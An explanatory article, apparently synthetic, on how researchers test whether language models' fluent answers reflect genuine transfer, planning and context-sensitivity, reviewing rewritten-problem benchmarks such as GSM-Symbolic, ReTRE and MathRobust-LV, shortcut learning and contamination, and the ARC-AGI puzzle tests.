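# Testing whether language models' fluent answers reflect transfer, planning and sensitivity to context

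## What a fluent answer does and does not show

A large language model is a computer program that continues the text it receives, using patterns learned from a vast body of text. Chat systems such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini run on such models, and people ask them about law, medicine, cooking, programming and nearly everything else. The answers are almost always fluent, but a fluent answer does not show how the model arrived at it, and therefore does not show how far people can rely on the next one. Researchers have built many tests to find out, most of which concern one of three abilities: applying a known method to a new problem, working out a sequence of steps that reaches a goal, and noticing that a detail of the situation makes the usual answer wrong.

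Fluent speech is fair evidence of thought in people, because what they say draws on what they know and want. Mahowald, Blank and colleagues (2023), in *Dissociating language and thought in large language models*, argue that it is a fallacy to make the same inference about machines. They separate knowledge of the rules and patterns of a language from the ability to use language to get something done, which also takes reasoning and knowledge of the world. Some patients with severe aphasia have lost almost all their language but can still play chess and do arithmetic. The worry about language models is the reverse, that they produce fluent language without thought. Evidence from human brains cannot settle whether this is true of a machine, so researchers have to test the machine.

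### How a model produces an answer

A model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of them, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers.

The probabilities come from training. In the first stage, developers give the model passages of real text, compare its prediction of each next token with the token that follows, and use the error to adjust the model's internal numbers. Working a problem out and having seen the passage before both lower the error, so training rewards both alike. Developers then train the model further on narrower material so that it answers questions instead of continuing them.

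A reasoning model is a language model further trained to write out intermediate text, called its chain of thought, before it answers. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, say this training usually starts with examples of worked reasoning, followed by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries problems and a program rewards the attempts whose results it can verify. The intermediate text matters because a model can do only a limited amount of computation before it produces each token. Each token then becomes input for the next step, so the model can build on intermediate results. All major general-purpose models now go through such training, according to Transformer's *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, so findings about older models that answered without a chain of thought may not hold for current ones.

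### How answers become a score

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions with a way of marking them. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) divide a benchmark into a task and a metric, which together represent a phenomenon. In GSM8K, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer grade-school word problems, and the metric is exact match, which counts an answer as correct only if it is identical to the one in the key. The score is the share of answers that match. Exact match is the most common metric, and about four in five of the 445 benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used it at least in part.

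The 93% describes performance on the task, but people who quote it usually want to make a claim about the phenomenon the task is meant to test. Construct validity is how well the result supports that claim. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) points out that nobody can measure a capability directly, as one can measure a person's height. Researchers can instead check whether several benchmarks for the same ability agree with one another, and whether they agree less with benchmarks for other abilities.

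### Transfer, planning, context-sensitivity and grounding

**Transfer** means applying knowledge or a method to a problem that differs from the ones on which the learner acquired it. Psychologists studied it in people long before language models existed. In near transfer the difference is small, as when a car driver rents a small truck and finds that familiar habits mostly work. In far transfer the difference is large. Perkins and Salomon (1992), in *Transfer of Learning*, give the example of a chess player who applies the principle of controlling the center to politics. They warn that near and far are intuitive notions with no exact measure. One of their examples is the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving rings between three pegs, which researchers have retold as a story about monsters passing crystal globes to one another. The rules are logically equivalent but everything on the surface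 is different, and they leave open whether going from one to the other is near or far transfer.

Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, replaced the single distance with nine dimensions. Three concern what the learner carries over: the kind of skill, the kind of improvement that researchers measure, and how much the learner has to remember unprompted. The other six concern the context, namely the field of knowledge, the physical setting, the time elapsed, the purpose, the social setting and the modality (such as speech or writing). A pupil who learns percentages in class and works out a discount in a shop months later is using the same arithmetic in a different place, at a different time and for a different purpose. Barnett and Ceci argued that the debate over far transfer had been deadlocked for a century because researchers had left such dimensions unspecified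 and so compared "apples and oranges".

Anyone who tests a model faces the same problem, with less information. A teacher knows roughly what the class has covered, but outsiders seldom know what a model's training text contained, so they often have to guess how much the test differs from it. Transfer can also fail in more than one way. *Transfer*, a review for biology and the life sciences, distinguishes students who do not recognize old material in a new setting from students who recognize it but struggle to apply it.

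**Planning** is finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal while respecting the rules for each action. Someone who wants to bring a wardrobe home on Saturday must collect a van after the hire firm opens at nine, reach the shop before it closes at noon, and have a second person there to lift. Each step needs certain things to be true beforehand and changes what is true afterwards. A plan can read well sentence by sentence and still fail, for example if the van goes back at eleven, before the wardrobe is picked up at half past eleven.

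**Context-sensitivity** means changing an answer when a relevant fact of the situation changes and keeping it when an irrelevant one does. A local who usually sends people to the station over a footbridge will suggest another route to a parent with a pram, because the bridge has stairs, but not to a parent in a red coat. The relevant fact may also be unstated, as when someone asks whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash and doesn't mention that the car has to be there. *Failure of contextual invariance in large language models* (2026) states that reliable inference should depend only on information that bears on the task.

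**Grounding** is the tie between words and what they are about, and writers use the term in three senses.

- In the supplied text: a tenant who wants to know the notice period reads this lease, whatever leases usually say.
- In the situation at hand: a waiter who hears "the same again, please" has to know what that table ordered.
- In the physical world: a baker knows what "springy" dough is from pressing it.

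Debates about whether models understand anything often focus on grounding in the physical sense. *Large Language Models* (2023) notes that in 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller distinguished linguistic form from meaning outside language. They illustrated the distinction with an imaginary octopus that learns the patterns in people's messages without ever seeing what the messages are about. A model can do well in one sense of grounding and badly in another, so the claim that a model "lacks grounding" is too vague to test unless it specifies the sense.

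### What can lie behind a right answer

In a small word problem, a museum charges adults 12 euros and children 5 euros, and the question is how much two adults and one child pay. A model correctly answers 29 euros.

A model that answers a question fluently may have worked the problem out, or it may have reproduced an answer from its training text, if the question appears on some website with its solution. Contamination is the presence of test items, or close copies of them, in the training data, and Bean and colleagues note that benchmarks built from old exams and earlier benchmarks are at higher risk of it. A model can also piece together an answer from similar questions without having seen an exact copy. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, uses the computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati's term for this, "approximate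 retrieval". It is not obvious how this differs from near transfer. Perkins and Salomon concede that even in people no absolute line separates transfer from ordinary learning, so it is probably better to ask how far questions can depart from familiar ones before the model stops answering correctly.

A model may also use a shortcut, which is a cue or habit that yields right answers on a test without the ability the test is meant to measure. For example, it might multiply the first number of people by the first price and the second number by the second price, then add the results. For two adults at 12 each and one child at 5, this gives the correct total, 2 × 12 + 1 × 5 = 29. If the question lists the child before the adults but keeps the prices in the same order, the habit gives 1 × 12 + 2 × 5 = 22, although the family still owes 29.

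Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, collected examples of shortcuts from beyond language. An image classifier can recognize cows by the grass they usually stand on, and then miss a cow on a beach. Rats that seemed to tell the colors of a maze apart were smelling the paint. A student who has learned a chapter by rote can outscore one who understood it if the exam asks for facts such as the number of Hannibal's elephants. They explain that such shortcuts escape notice because developers usually test a system on items from the same source as the training items, where the shortcut works as well as the intended method. If every question in a benchmark lists people and prices in the same order, a model with the habit described above scores 100%, and adding ten thousand more questions of that kind would not expose it.

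A model's own explanation sometimes shows that it reached a correct answer by a shortcut. In *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning*, Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) asked models to solve colored-grid puzzles and state the rule they had used. In one puzzle, the intended rule was to return the color in the middle of a row. Claude Sonnet 4, a model from 2025, gave the correct output, but its stated rule was to find the colors that occur least often, sort them by their code numbers and return the second smallest. The code numbers were arbitrary labels for the colors.

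But an unfamiliar method is not necessarily a shortcut. Millière and Rathkopf imagine a model that adds numbers by a general procedure unlike the one people use, and they see no reason to deny that it can add. A giant table of memorized sums would be different, because it fails on any sum it doesn't contain. They seem right to judge a method by whether it still works when the question changes, regardless of how strange it is.

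### What can lie behind a wrong answer

The model may fail the museum question because it cannot do such problems. It may also have written "29 euros" when the marking program accepted only "29", or reached its output limit before giving the answer. The question may have been unclear, if the "child" was seventeen and the museum's age rules were missing.

Cognitive scientists distinguish competence, which is what a system is able to do, from performance, which is what it does under the conditions of one test. The distinction goes back to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and Firestone (2020) applied it to machines in *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*. An adult who says "I swimmed yesterday" knows the past tense of "swim" but has made a slip. Babies drop their favorite toys without seeming to expect them to fall, but poor control of their hands could explain that. Psychologists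 therefore look for signs that babies know objects fall that don't depend on hand control, such as how long a baby stares at an object that appears to float.

Firestone speaks of competence as knowledge, which some readers will be reluctant to ascribe to a program. Millière and Rathkopf avoid the word by defining competence as the computational capacity to meet a standard of success under ideal conditions. They also list ways a test can hide competence. The test may demand something extra. For example, a model may assign a higher probability to "every child has studied" than to "every child have studied", yet fail when asked to name the better sentence by number. The test may also allow too little computation, for instance by capping the chain of thought at a few hundred tokens. Or a second process inside the model, such as recall of memorized answers, may interfere with a method that would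 have worked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds the format of the prompt and the length of the text the model has to handle.

Any failure could be excused this way unless researchers remove the suspected obstacle and test again. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers do not learn to speak, possibly because of the shape of their throats, so researchers taught a chimpanzee named Nim sign language. Nim learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, and Firestone takes this as grounds for thinking that the ability really was missing. A claim that a model has a hidden ability should be tested the same way, by lifting the output limit, clarifying the question and accepting "29 euros" as an answer, then checking whether the model still fails.

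### Two ways to change a question

A single answer, right or wrong, fits too many explanations, so a test has to vary the question and check how the answer changes. Mitchell describes Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s that tapped out the answers to sums with a hoof and convinced many experts. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst varied the conditions and found that Hans failed whenever the questioner did not know the answer, because the horse had been reading faces.

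Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, adapted two such designs from software engineering for programs that process language. In an invariance test, the researcher makes a change that should not matter, and the answer should stay the same:

- *Adults pay 12 euros and children 5. What do two adults and one child pay?* (29)
- *Adults pay 12 euros and children 5. What do one child and two adults pay?* (still 29)

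In a directional expectation test, the change does matter, and the answer should move in a way that the researcher can state beforehand:

- *Adults pay 12 euros and children 5. What do two adults and one child pay?* (29)
- *Adults pay 12 euros and children 5, but children enter free today. What do two adults and one child pay?* (24)

*Test It Before You Trust It* (2025) explains that both designs check how two outputs relate, not only whether one output is correct, so they are useful even without an answer key. For example, if someone adds an insult to a complaint about an airline, a program that rates how positive a message is should not rate the complaint higher than before, whatever the correct original rating was.

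Neither an invariance test nor a directional test is enough alone. An invariance test requires the model to give the same answer to the original question and the changed one, so a program that answers 29 to everything passes every such test. A directional test requires the answer to change in the expected way. If the researcher checks only that the answer changed, a program that reacts to any edit will pass. A model can also give the same wrong answer both times, so where an answer key exists the researcher should mark the original answer as well. One pair of questions is still a small sample. *Humanity's First Exam* (2026) uses five versions of each question because success with a single phrasing may be due to lucky wording.

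The designs also depend on a judgment about which changes matter, which can be wrong. Replacing 12 and 5 euros with 12.35 and 4.85 keeps the method the same but makes the arithmetic harder. If the model then fails, it may have multiplied incorrectly rather than failed to transfer the method.

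## Rewritten problems: does the method survive a change of surface?

A simple way to test transfer is to take a problem that a model already solves and change its names, numbers or story while keeping the same solution method. A model that worked out the original should also solve the new version, but one that recalled the answer from its training text probably won't. Many of these tests start from GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, because its questions are easy, each has a single numerical answer, and copies have been on the internet since 2021.

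### One problem and its variants

In one GSM8K problem, someone has 31 building blocks, 8 stuffed animals and 9 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 62 toys, and the question is how many balls the tube held. The answer is 62 − (31 + 8 + 9) = 14.

To make a template, a researcher replaces the names and numbers with variables and writes the answer as a formula:

balls = total − (blocks + animals + rings)

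The researcher also sets a range for each variable and adds conditions, for example that the answer must be a positive whole number. A program can then produce as many versions as anyone wants:

- *Omar has 47 building blocks, 26 stuffed animals and 18 stacking rings for his niece. He buys a tube of bouncy balls, which brings the total to 210 toys. How many balls did the tube hold?* (210 − 91 = 119)

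A further variant adds a clause that has no bearing on the answer:

- *The same question, with the remark that six of the building blocks have chipped corners.* (still 119)

A model that uses every number in the problem may subtract the six chipped blocks and get 210 − (41 + 26 + 18) = 125.

### GSM-Symbolic and GSM-NoOp

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024), in *GSM-Symbolic*, made templates of this kind from 100 GSM8K questions and generated 50 versions of each, making 50 tests of 100 questions. They ran 25 models, ranging from those with two billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) to OpenAI's GPT-4o and its early reasoning model o1-preview. Each prompt contained eight worked examples before the question. For a second set, GSM-NoOp, they added a clause that seems relevant but isn't. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for four of the models.

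| Model | Original questions | New names and numbers | With an irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9B (instruction-tuned) | 87.0 | 79.1 | 22.3 |
| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Changing the names and numbers lowered most models' accuracy by a few points, and new numbers lowered it more than new names did. Adding an irrelevant clause lowered it far more. The paper's widely quoted drop of "up to 65%" is in percentage points and refers to Phi-3-mini, which fell from 83.7% on the full GSM8K test to 18.0%. In the best-known example, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, and five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. The correct answer is 190, but both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

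Mirzadeh and colleagues also added clauses that change the answer, such as a second price step and a discount on a phone call. With two of these clauses, Gemma2-9B fell to 41.8%, but o1-preview still scored 94.0%, well above its 77.4% with one irrelevant clause. o1-preview therefore had less trouble carrying out a long solution than leaving out irrelevant information.

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were imitating reasoning steps from their training data and were not capable of genuine logical reasoning. This conclusion drew wide attention, but later work has weakened two parts of the evidence for it.

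### New numbers, or harder numbers?

In *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025) questioned the statistics of Mirzadeh and colleagues, who had found it noteworthy that a model's score varied between sets of 100 questions, by more than 12 points for Gemma2-9B. Some variation is expected by chance. If a model answers each of N questions correctly with probability p, independently of the others, the number of correct answers has a standard deviation of √(N·p·(1−p)). For N = 100 and p = 0.8 this is 4, so about 95% of sets should score between 72 and 88.

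Ivanova and colleagues also noticed that the new numbers were larger. The published template for the toy problem draws a total between 100 and 500 and a number of balls between 85 and 200, so it can never produce the original question, where these numbers are 62 and 14. Small models make more mistakes adding larger numbers. Ivanova and colleagues estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three sums in the problem right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges and 86.6% of the time with ranges closer to the original. That 4.5-point gap is most of the 5.9 points the model lost overall, but it comes from one template, and the same calculation for Llama3-8B gave less than one point.

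In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not statistically significant under these assumptions, but rejected the assumptions. They argued that a reasoner who has understood a question should not get it right in one version and wrong in the next. They also extracted the equations from Gemma2-9B's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the rewritten set. Even compounded over several steps per problem, that difference is too small to explain a loss of eight points.

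In 2026, researchers reran 20 of the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with a statistical method that allows each question its own difficulty. Eight of the 20 did significantly worse on the rewritten questions. After the researchers corrected for testing 20 models at once, only Microsoft's small model Phi-2 did. They also confirmed that the rewritten questions contain larger integers, and adjusting for the size of those integers removed the effect in about half of the eight models. With the original prompt, Phi-2 scored 60% on the original questions and 40% on the rewritten ones. When it wrote a short Python program for each problem and the computer did the arithmetic, it scored 63% and 67%, so it was apparently setting the problems up correctly and then miscalculating. Number size explained little of the drop for Gemma2-9B and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics,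 and imitation of familiar examples remains a plausible cause.

Nineteen of the 20 models still scored slightly lower on the rewritten questions. A small general decline is therefore likely, but larger numbers in the questions could cause it as easily as memorized answers could. The rerun included no model above 27 billion parameters. For the strongest models there is hardly a decline to explain, since GPT-4o had lost only a tenth of a point in 2024.

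### Irrelevant clauses, or ambiguous ones?

The losses on GSM-NoOp are much too large to attribute to chance or arithmetic errors, but some of the clauses it adds are not clearly irrelevant. One question gives the prices of ten loaves and ten muffins and asks how much more the loaves cost "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The answer key gives $60, which includes the donated items, but o1-preview and o1-mini both left them out and answered $39. A careful person might do the same, because people seldom mention a donation in a question unless it matters.

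Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the GSM-NoOp questions, so in March 2026 other researchers built a substitute. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write an extra clause for each of 1,000 GSM-Symbolic questions, then had GPT-5.5 judge whether each clause could reasonably affect the answer. Only 117 of the 945 usable questions had a clause judged irrelevant. For example, a bulk discount starting at 50 items counted as irrelevant when the buyer wanted fewer, but a remark that the same item had been on sale last month for 12 euros was rejected because a reader could take either price to be the valid one.

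On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed a drop similar to the one from 2024. On the 117 questions that passed the filter, they lost between zero and two points, a loss statistically indistinguishable from zero. GPT-4o was the August 2024 version, so progress since then cannot explain why its drop disappeared. The filter may have kept the clauses that are easiest to ignore, and 117 questions is a small sample. When Claude Opus judged the clauses instead, it passed about 36% of them, and the losses were still indistinguishable from zero.

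Ambiguity does not explain every model's drop in score, however. Golsefid (2026), in *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, added sentences to the same 100 original problems after a language model had confirmed that the sentences were irrelevant. On a score that gives more weight to heavily altered questions, OpenAI's o4-mini went from 0.98 to 0.97 and Gemini 2.5 Flash stayed at about 0.94, while GPT-4o-mini fell from 0.89 to 0.68. The score of the much weaker Phi-4-mini did not fall at all, so weaker models are not always more easily distracted.

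Untidy wording has a similar effect. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *GSM-Noise*, altered grade-school problems to resemble the messy input of real users and found that this hurt open models such as Llama and Qwen more than closed ones. Models did better when they rewrote the question cleanly before solving it. The improvement was 2 to 12% with prompting alone and 3 to 25% after reinforcement learning. Some of the errors therefore came from misreading the question.

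### Near and far rewrites

In a template rewrite the toys remain toys, so it tests only near transfer. Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ReTRE*, wanted to control how far a rewrite moves from the original, and they varied the subject and the format separately:

- **Near subject:** the same problem in another scientific or technical field.
- **Far subject:** the same problem in a field such as economics, law or psychology.
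- **Near format:** the same information in a table.
- **Far format:** part of the information in a diagram, so that the model needs both the text and the picture.

For example, the question of which power of 4 equals 8 becomes one about a system whose capacity grows by a factor of 4 at each iteration and has to reach 8 units. The answer is 3/2 in both cases.

Language models rewrite the problems in three stages. They first extract the structure of the solution, then plan how to move it to the new setting, and finally write the new problem. At each stage, one model produces the material and another checks it for faults such as a wrong answer or an answer that appears in the question. If the material fails the check, the first model tries again, and after too many failures the pipeline drops the problem.

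Li and colleagues applied this to MATH500, a set of 500 competition-style mathematics problems, and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. They obtained complete sets of rewrites for 306 MATH500 problems and 103 GPQA problems. A chemistry problem cannot move into law without calling for different knowledge, so for science questions the pipeline creates a fictional setting and states its rules in the question. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for three of the models, one of them both with and without reasoning.

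| Test and model | Original | Near subject | Far subject | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Gemini 3 Pro | 93.1 | 87.5 | 84.9 | 93.5 | 84.6 |
| MATH500, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning | 93.5 | 85.9 | 81.6 | 91.8 | 89.5 |
| MATH500, Claude Haiku 4.5 without | 91.2 | 80.6 | 79.0 | 88.2 | 85.3 |
| MATH500, GPT-5 mini | 89.9 | 82.9 | 80.0 | 91.2 | 76.8 |
| GPQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3 | 82.5 | 81.6 | 88.3 | 70.0 |
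| GPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 with reasoning | 70.9 | 72.8 | 66.0 | 71.8 | 62.1 |
| GPQA, Claude Haiku 4.5 without | 58.3 | 66.0 | 54.4 | 57.3 | 54.4 |
| GPQA, GPT-5 mini | 84.5 | 79.6 | 68.9 | 81.6 | 68.0 |

Li and colleagues describe performance as stable under near transfer and much worse under far transfer. That fits the results for changes of format, where tables lowered scores only slightly and sometimes raised them, but it fits the results for changes of subject less well. On MATH500, Gemini 3 Pro lost 5.6 points when the problem moved to a nearby field and only 2.6 more when it moved to a distant one, and the other models in the table show the same pattern. Most of the loss therefore appeared as soon as the problem was rewritten, even for a nearby field. The diagram results are hard to interpret as evidence about transfer, because a model can know the method and still misread the picture.

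Larger models generally did better, though not at every step up in size, and the gap between original and rewritten problems did not close. Among Qwen3-VL models, the smallest (2 billion parameters) scored 62.7% on the original mathematics problems and 45.4% on the far-subject versions, and the largest (235 billion) scored 89.9% and 72.5%, a drop of about 17 points in each case.

Li and colleagues also trained the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL on MATH500 itself in two ways. They used supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given solutions, and reinforcement learning, in which it learns from its own attempts.

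| Training on MATH500 | Original | Near subject | Far subject | Table | Diagram |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.5 | 64.4 | 59.5 | 75.2 | 68.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 100.0 | 47.1 | 48.0 | 55.6 | 43.4 |
| Reinforcement learning | 85.3 | 74.2 | 69.0 | 85.3 | 76.8 |

The fine-tuned model solved every problem it had trained on but fewer than half of the same problems rewritten in a new subject, a drop of about 50 points. It did worse on the rewritten problems than it had before the training. Researchers rarely know that the training data contained the test, as they did here, so the result gives an idea of how contamination can affect scores when the training data is unknown.

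The reinforcement learning result is harder to interpret. The model improved on all four kinds of rewrite, as one would expect if it had learned methods rather than texts. But the mathematical rewrites usually keep the original answer, and the model had already practiced on the originals. Nobody tested it on problems unrelated to its training set. Results from one small model on one dataset are also not enough to rank the two kinds of training in general.

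### Does a rewrite keep the difficulty constant?

All of these comparisons assume that the new version is no harder than the old one. Kirtane, Khanna and Relan (2025), in *MathRobust-LV*, removed one possible source of added difficulty by leaving every number unchanged. They had Claude and Gemini models write four new versions of each of 130 high-school competition problems, with a new story and new variable names, and checked them by hand. Of the 34 models tested, the small OpenMath-Nemotron-1.5B did worst, losing 11.5 percentage points. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 97.7% to 96.9%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's did not fall.

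Their own printed example shows how a rewrite can go wrong. In the original, Denali walks 16 dogs and Nate walks 12, and both earn the same amount per dog. The ratio of their pay would be the same if Denali gained 4x dogs as if x of Nate's dogs went to Denali. This gives

(16 + 4x) / 12 = (16 + x) / (12 − x), so x = 5.

In the new version, Alice owns 16 first editions and Bob owns 12 signed copies. The question concerns the ratio of Alice's first editions to Bob's signed copies, and Bob may give Alice y of his signed copies. But a signed copy does not become a first edition by changing hands. Read literally, the problem gives

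(16 + 4y) / 12 = 16 / (12 − y), so y = 8.

The answer key still has 5, so a model gets the mark by recognizing the familiar problem and loses it by reading the sentence exactly as written. GPT-5's whole drop is about four of the 520 rewritten questions, so a few mismatches like this would be enough to produce it.

Li and colleagues asked graduate students to check the rewrites of 50 problems from each test. For the mathematics problems, the answer key was right in 96% of the near-subject versions and 98% of the far ones. Wrong keys could therefore explain a good part of Gemini 3 Pro's 5.6-point loss on near subjects, though not the ten points that Claude Haiku 4.5 lost without reasoning. For GPQA the keys were right, but the students found the core reasoning steps similar to the original's in only 53% of the near-subject versions and 54% of the far ones, because the fictional settings add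 steps. These settings can also make a question easier by stating rules that readers of the original have to know already. That may be why Claude Haiku 4.5's score without reasoning rose from 58.3% to 66.0%. The subject rewrites of GPQA are probably better regarded as new problems than as versions of the old ones.

### Changed rules

Some older tests keep the general method but change a rule that questions normally leave unstated. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Zhaofeng Wu and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 and other models to add numbers in unusual bases. In base nine the carry comes at nine instead of ten, so 27 + 35 is 63, not 62. The models did far better in base ten. They often had some success in the other bases, which suggests they weren't relying on recall alone, but their skill evidently depended on practice with base ten. People would also be slower in base nine, which few have ever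 tried.

A longer dispute concerned letter strings. If *a b c* changes to *a b d*, what should *i j k* change to? Most people say *i j l*. Taylor Webb, Keith Holyoak and Hongjing Lu reported in 2023 that GPT-3 did as well as college students or better on such problems. Martha Lewis and Melanie Mitchell then gave people and GPT models the same kind of problem with a shuffled alphabet printed in the question. If the alphabet begins *k r a w f* and *k r a* changes to *k r w*, then *r a w* should change to *r a f*. People did about as well as before, but the models did clearly worse. The human results are direct evidence that the new version was not much harder for someone who had the method.

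Webb and colleagues replied that a shuffled alphabet requires counting positions in an unfamiliar list, which models of that period did badly for reasons unrelated to analogy. GPT-4 reached human level once it could write and run code to do the counting. The reply explains the failure well, although the students had needed no such help. The models in dispute answered without a trained chain of thought. A reasoning model can work through the printed alphabet letter by letter before it answers, so these drops are weak evidence about current systems. Planning researchers use a related design that replaces the meaningful names in a task with random strings.

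### What a drop proves

When the rewrite is sound and the sample large enough, a drop in score proves that the original score overstated how well the model handles that kind of problem. Finding the cause requires looking at which problems the model fails, because an average can't reveal it. Suppose two models both fall from 90 correct answers to 80. One fails the same ten additional problems in every version, which points to memorized answers or faulty templates. The other fails a different ten each time, which points to slips.

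A suitable measure, which Mirzadeh and colleagues propose, is how often a model solves the renamed version of a problem when it solved the original. A reasoner that never makes mistakes would score 100%, but Gemma2-9B did not. Researchers can calculate this only from results for each question, which many papers leave out.

A steady score is weak evidence too, because the GSM-Symbolic templates are public and developers can train a model on thousands of variants. Mirzadeh and colleagues trained Phi-3.5-mini on 10,000 generated questions with one extra relevant clause. The model improved slightly on questions of that kind but got worse on questions with two extra clauses.

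A model can also keep its score by ignoring anything added to a question. Golsefid included questions with an impossible premise, where the right response is to point out the problem. Both o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash had ignored irrelevant sentences almost perfectly, but they pointed out the impossible premise only 7 to 8% of the time. Otherwise, they mostly did the arithmetic and gave a number.

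## Unfamiliar puzzles: learning a rule from a few examples or by exploring

Even when a problem is rewritten, a model may have trained thousands of times on the method for solving it. Some researchers therefore try to make every task new. The person or model taking the test gets a few examples of an unknown rule, or a game without instructions, and has to work out the rule and then use it. The best-known tests of this kind are the three versions of the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), the first of which the computer scientist François Chollet introduced in 2019.

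### A grid task, step by step

An ARC task consists of a few pairs of colored grids and one further grid whose partner is missing. People see pictures, but language models usually receive rows of digits, with each digit from 0 to 9 standing for a color. Here is a very small task in the same format, where 0 is the black background:

```
          Example 1     Example 2     Test
Input     0 4 0         7 7 0         6 0 0
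          0 0 0         0 0 0         0 0 0
          2 2 0         0 0 3         0 1 1

Output    0 0 0         0 0 0           ?
          0 0 0         0 0 0
          2 2 0         0 0 3
```

1. The solver compares each input with its output. In both examples one shape disappears and the other stays.
2. The solver looks for a rule that fits every example, such as "remove the upper shape". Size can't be the reason, because the shape that disappears is the smaller one in the first example and the larger one in the second.
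3. The solver applies the rule to the test grid, so the single 6 goes and the two 1s stay.
4. The solver writes out the whole output grid. Only an exact match counts, so one wrong cell fails the task.

Real grids have up to 30 by 30 cells, and their rules are less obvious.

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet defined intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By this definition, a high level of skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can produce it. A person who took up chess last month may play as well as a program that needed millions of games, but the person learned from far less. A fair comparison also requires that nobody start with more knowledge, so Chollet built the tasks on what psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist and that one thing can lie inside another.

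### From ARC-AGI-1 to ARC-AGI-2

Scores on the original set of tasks, now called ARC-AGI-1, stayed low for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% of the private tasks by trying combinations of hand-written operations, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The foundation, which Chollet co-founded, runs the tests. In 2024 the best entry reached 53.5%, using a model that trained further on each task's examples during the test. A pre-release version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 then scored 76% at low effort and 88% at high effort on a different set of 100 tasks.

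ARC-AGI-2, released in March 2025, kept the grids but combined several steps or rules in one task. People need about five minutes for each task, compared with 30 seconds for one from ARC-AGI-1. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) reports that the winner of the 2025 competition scored 24% at 20 cents per task. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that one year later the winning score was 91.25% and four teams had passed the foundation's 85% target.

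By then the designers had come to doubt that grid tasks were still new to the models. The private test tasks resemble the public ones, so a developer can ask a model to invent and solve similar tasks, check the solutions with a program, and train the model on the reasoning that worked. After millions of such tasks, almost any private task will be close to one the model has practiced. The designers believe something like this has happened, intentionally or not.

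Their evidence comes from a test of Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think. In its chain of thought, the model referred to the digit 3 as green and the digit 6 as magenta. These are ARC's colors, but the prompt contained only digits and mentioned neither ARC nor any color code, so the model's training data almost certainly included ARC material. The model could have learned the color code from published articles and software about ARC, so the remark doesn't show how many practice tasks were in the training data or how much they raised the score.

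Beger and colleagues tested whether scores change when the ten digits are replaced with ten symbols such as "!" and "&", which leaves every task the same. They gave each version to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 twice.

| Public tasks | Digits (two runs) | Symbols (two runs) |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 77.2%, 80.8% | 63.2%, 67.1% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 22.5%, 23.5% | 16.8%, 13.5% |

The model depended on the familiar format, though it still solved most ARC-AGI-1 tasks without it. Beger and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to training on ARC tasks. Another possible explanation is that strings of punctuation are harder for a model to read as a grid. This preliminary test of one model can't separate the two explanations.

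### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, replaces the examples with small turn-based games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colors and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains what the keys do or what counts as winning. The official prompt tells a model that it is playing a game and should try to win, but the model has to work out the rest by acting and watching what changes. The first level is easy enough that random moves sometimes complete it, and later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones.

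The designers checked novelty by comparing programs that solve the games. They regard two games as too similar if one program that solves both is at least 50% shorter than the two separate programs combined. For example, two games that each need a 200-line program are too similar if a single program of 200 lines or fewer can solve both. The designers also avoided letters, numbers, recognizable pictures and resemblances to existing video games. The program test compares the new games only with each other, so it can't show how far they are from a model's training data. For that reason, the designers deliberately made the 110 private games different from the 25 public ones, as well as harder.

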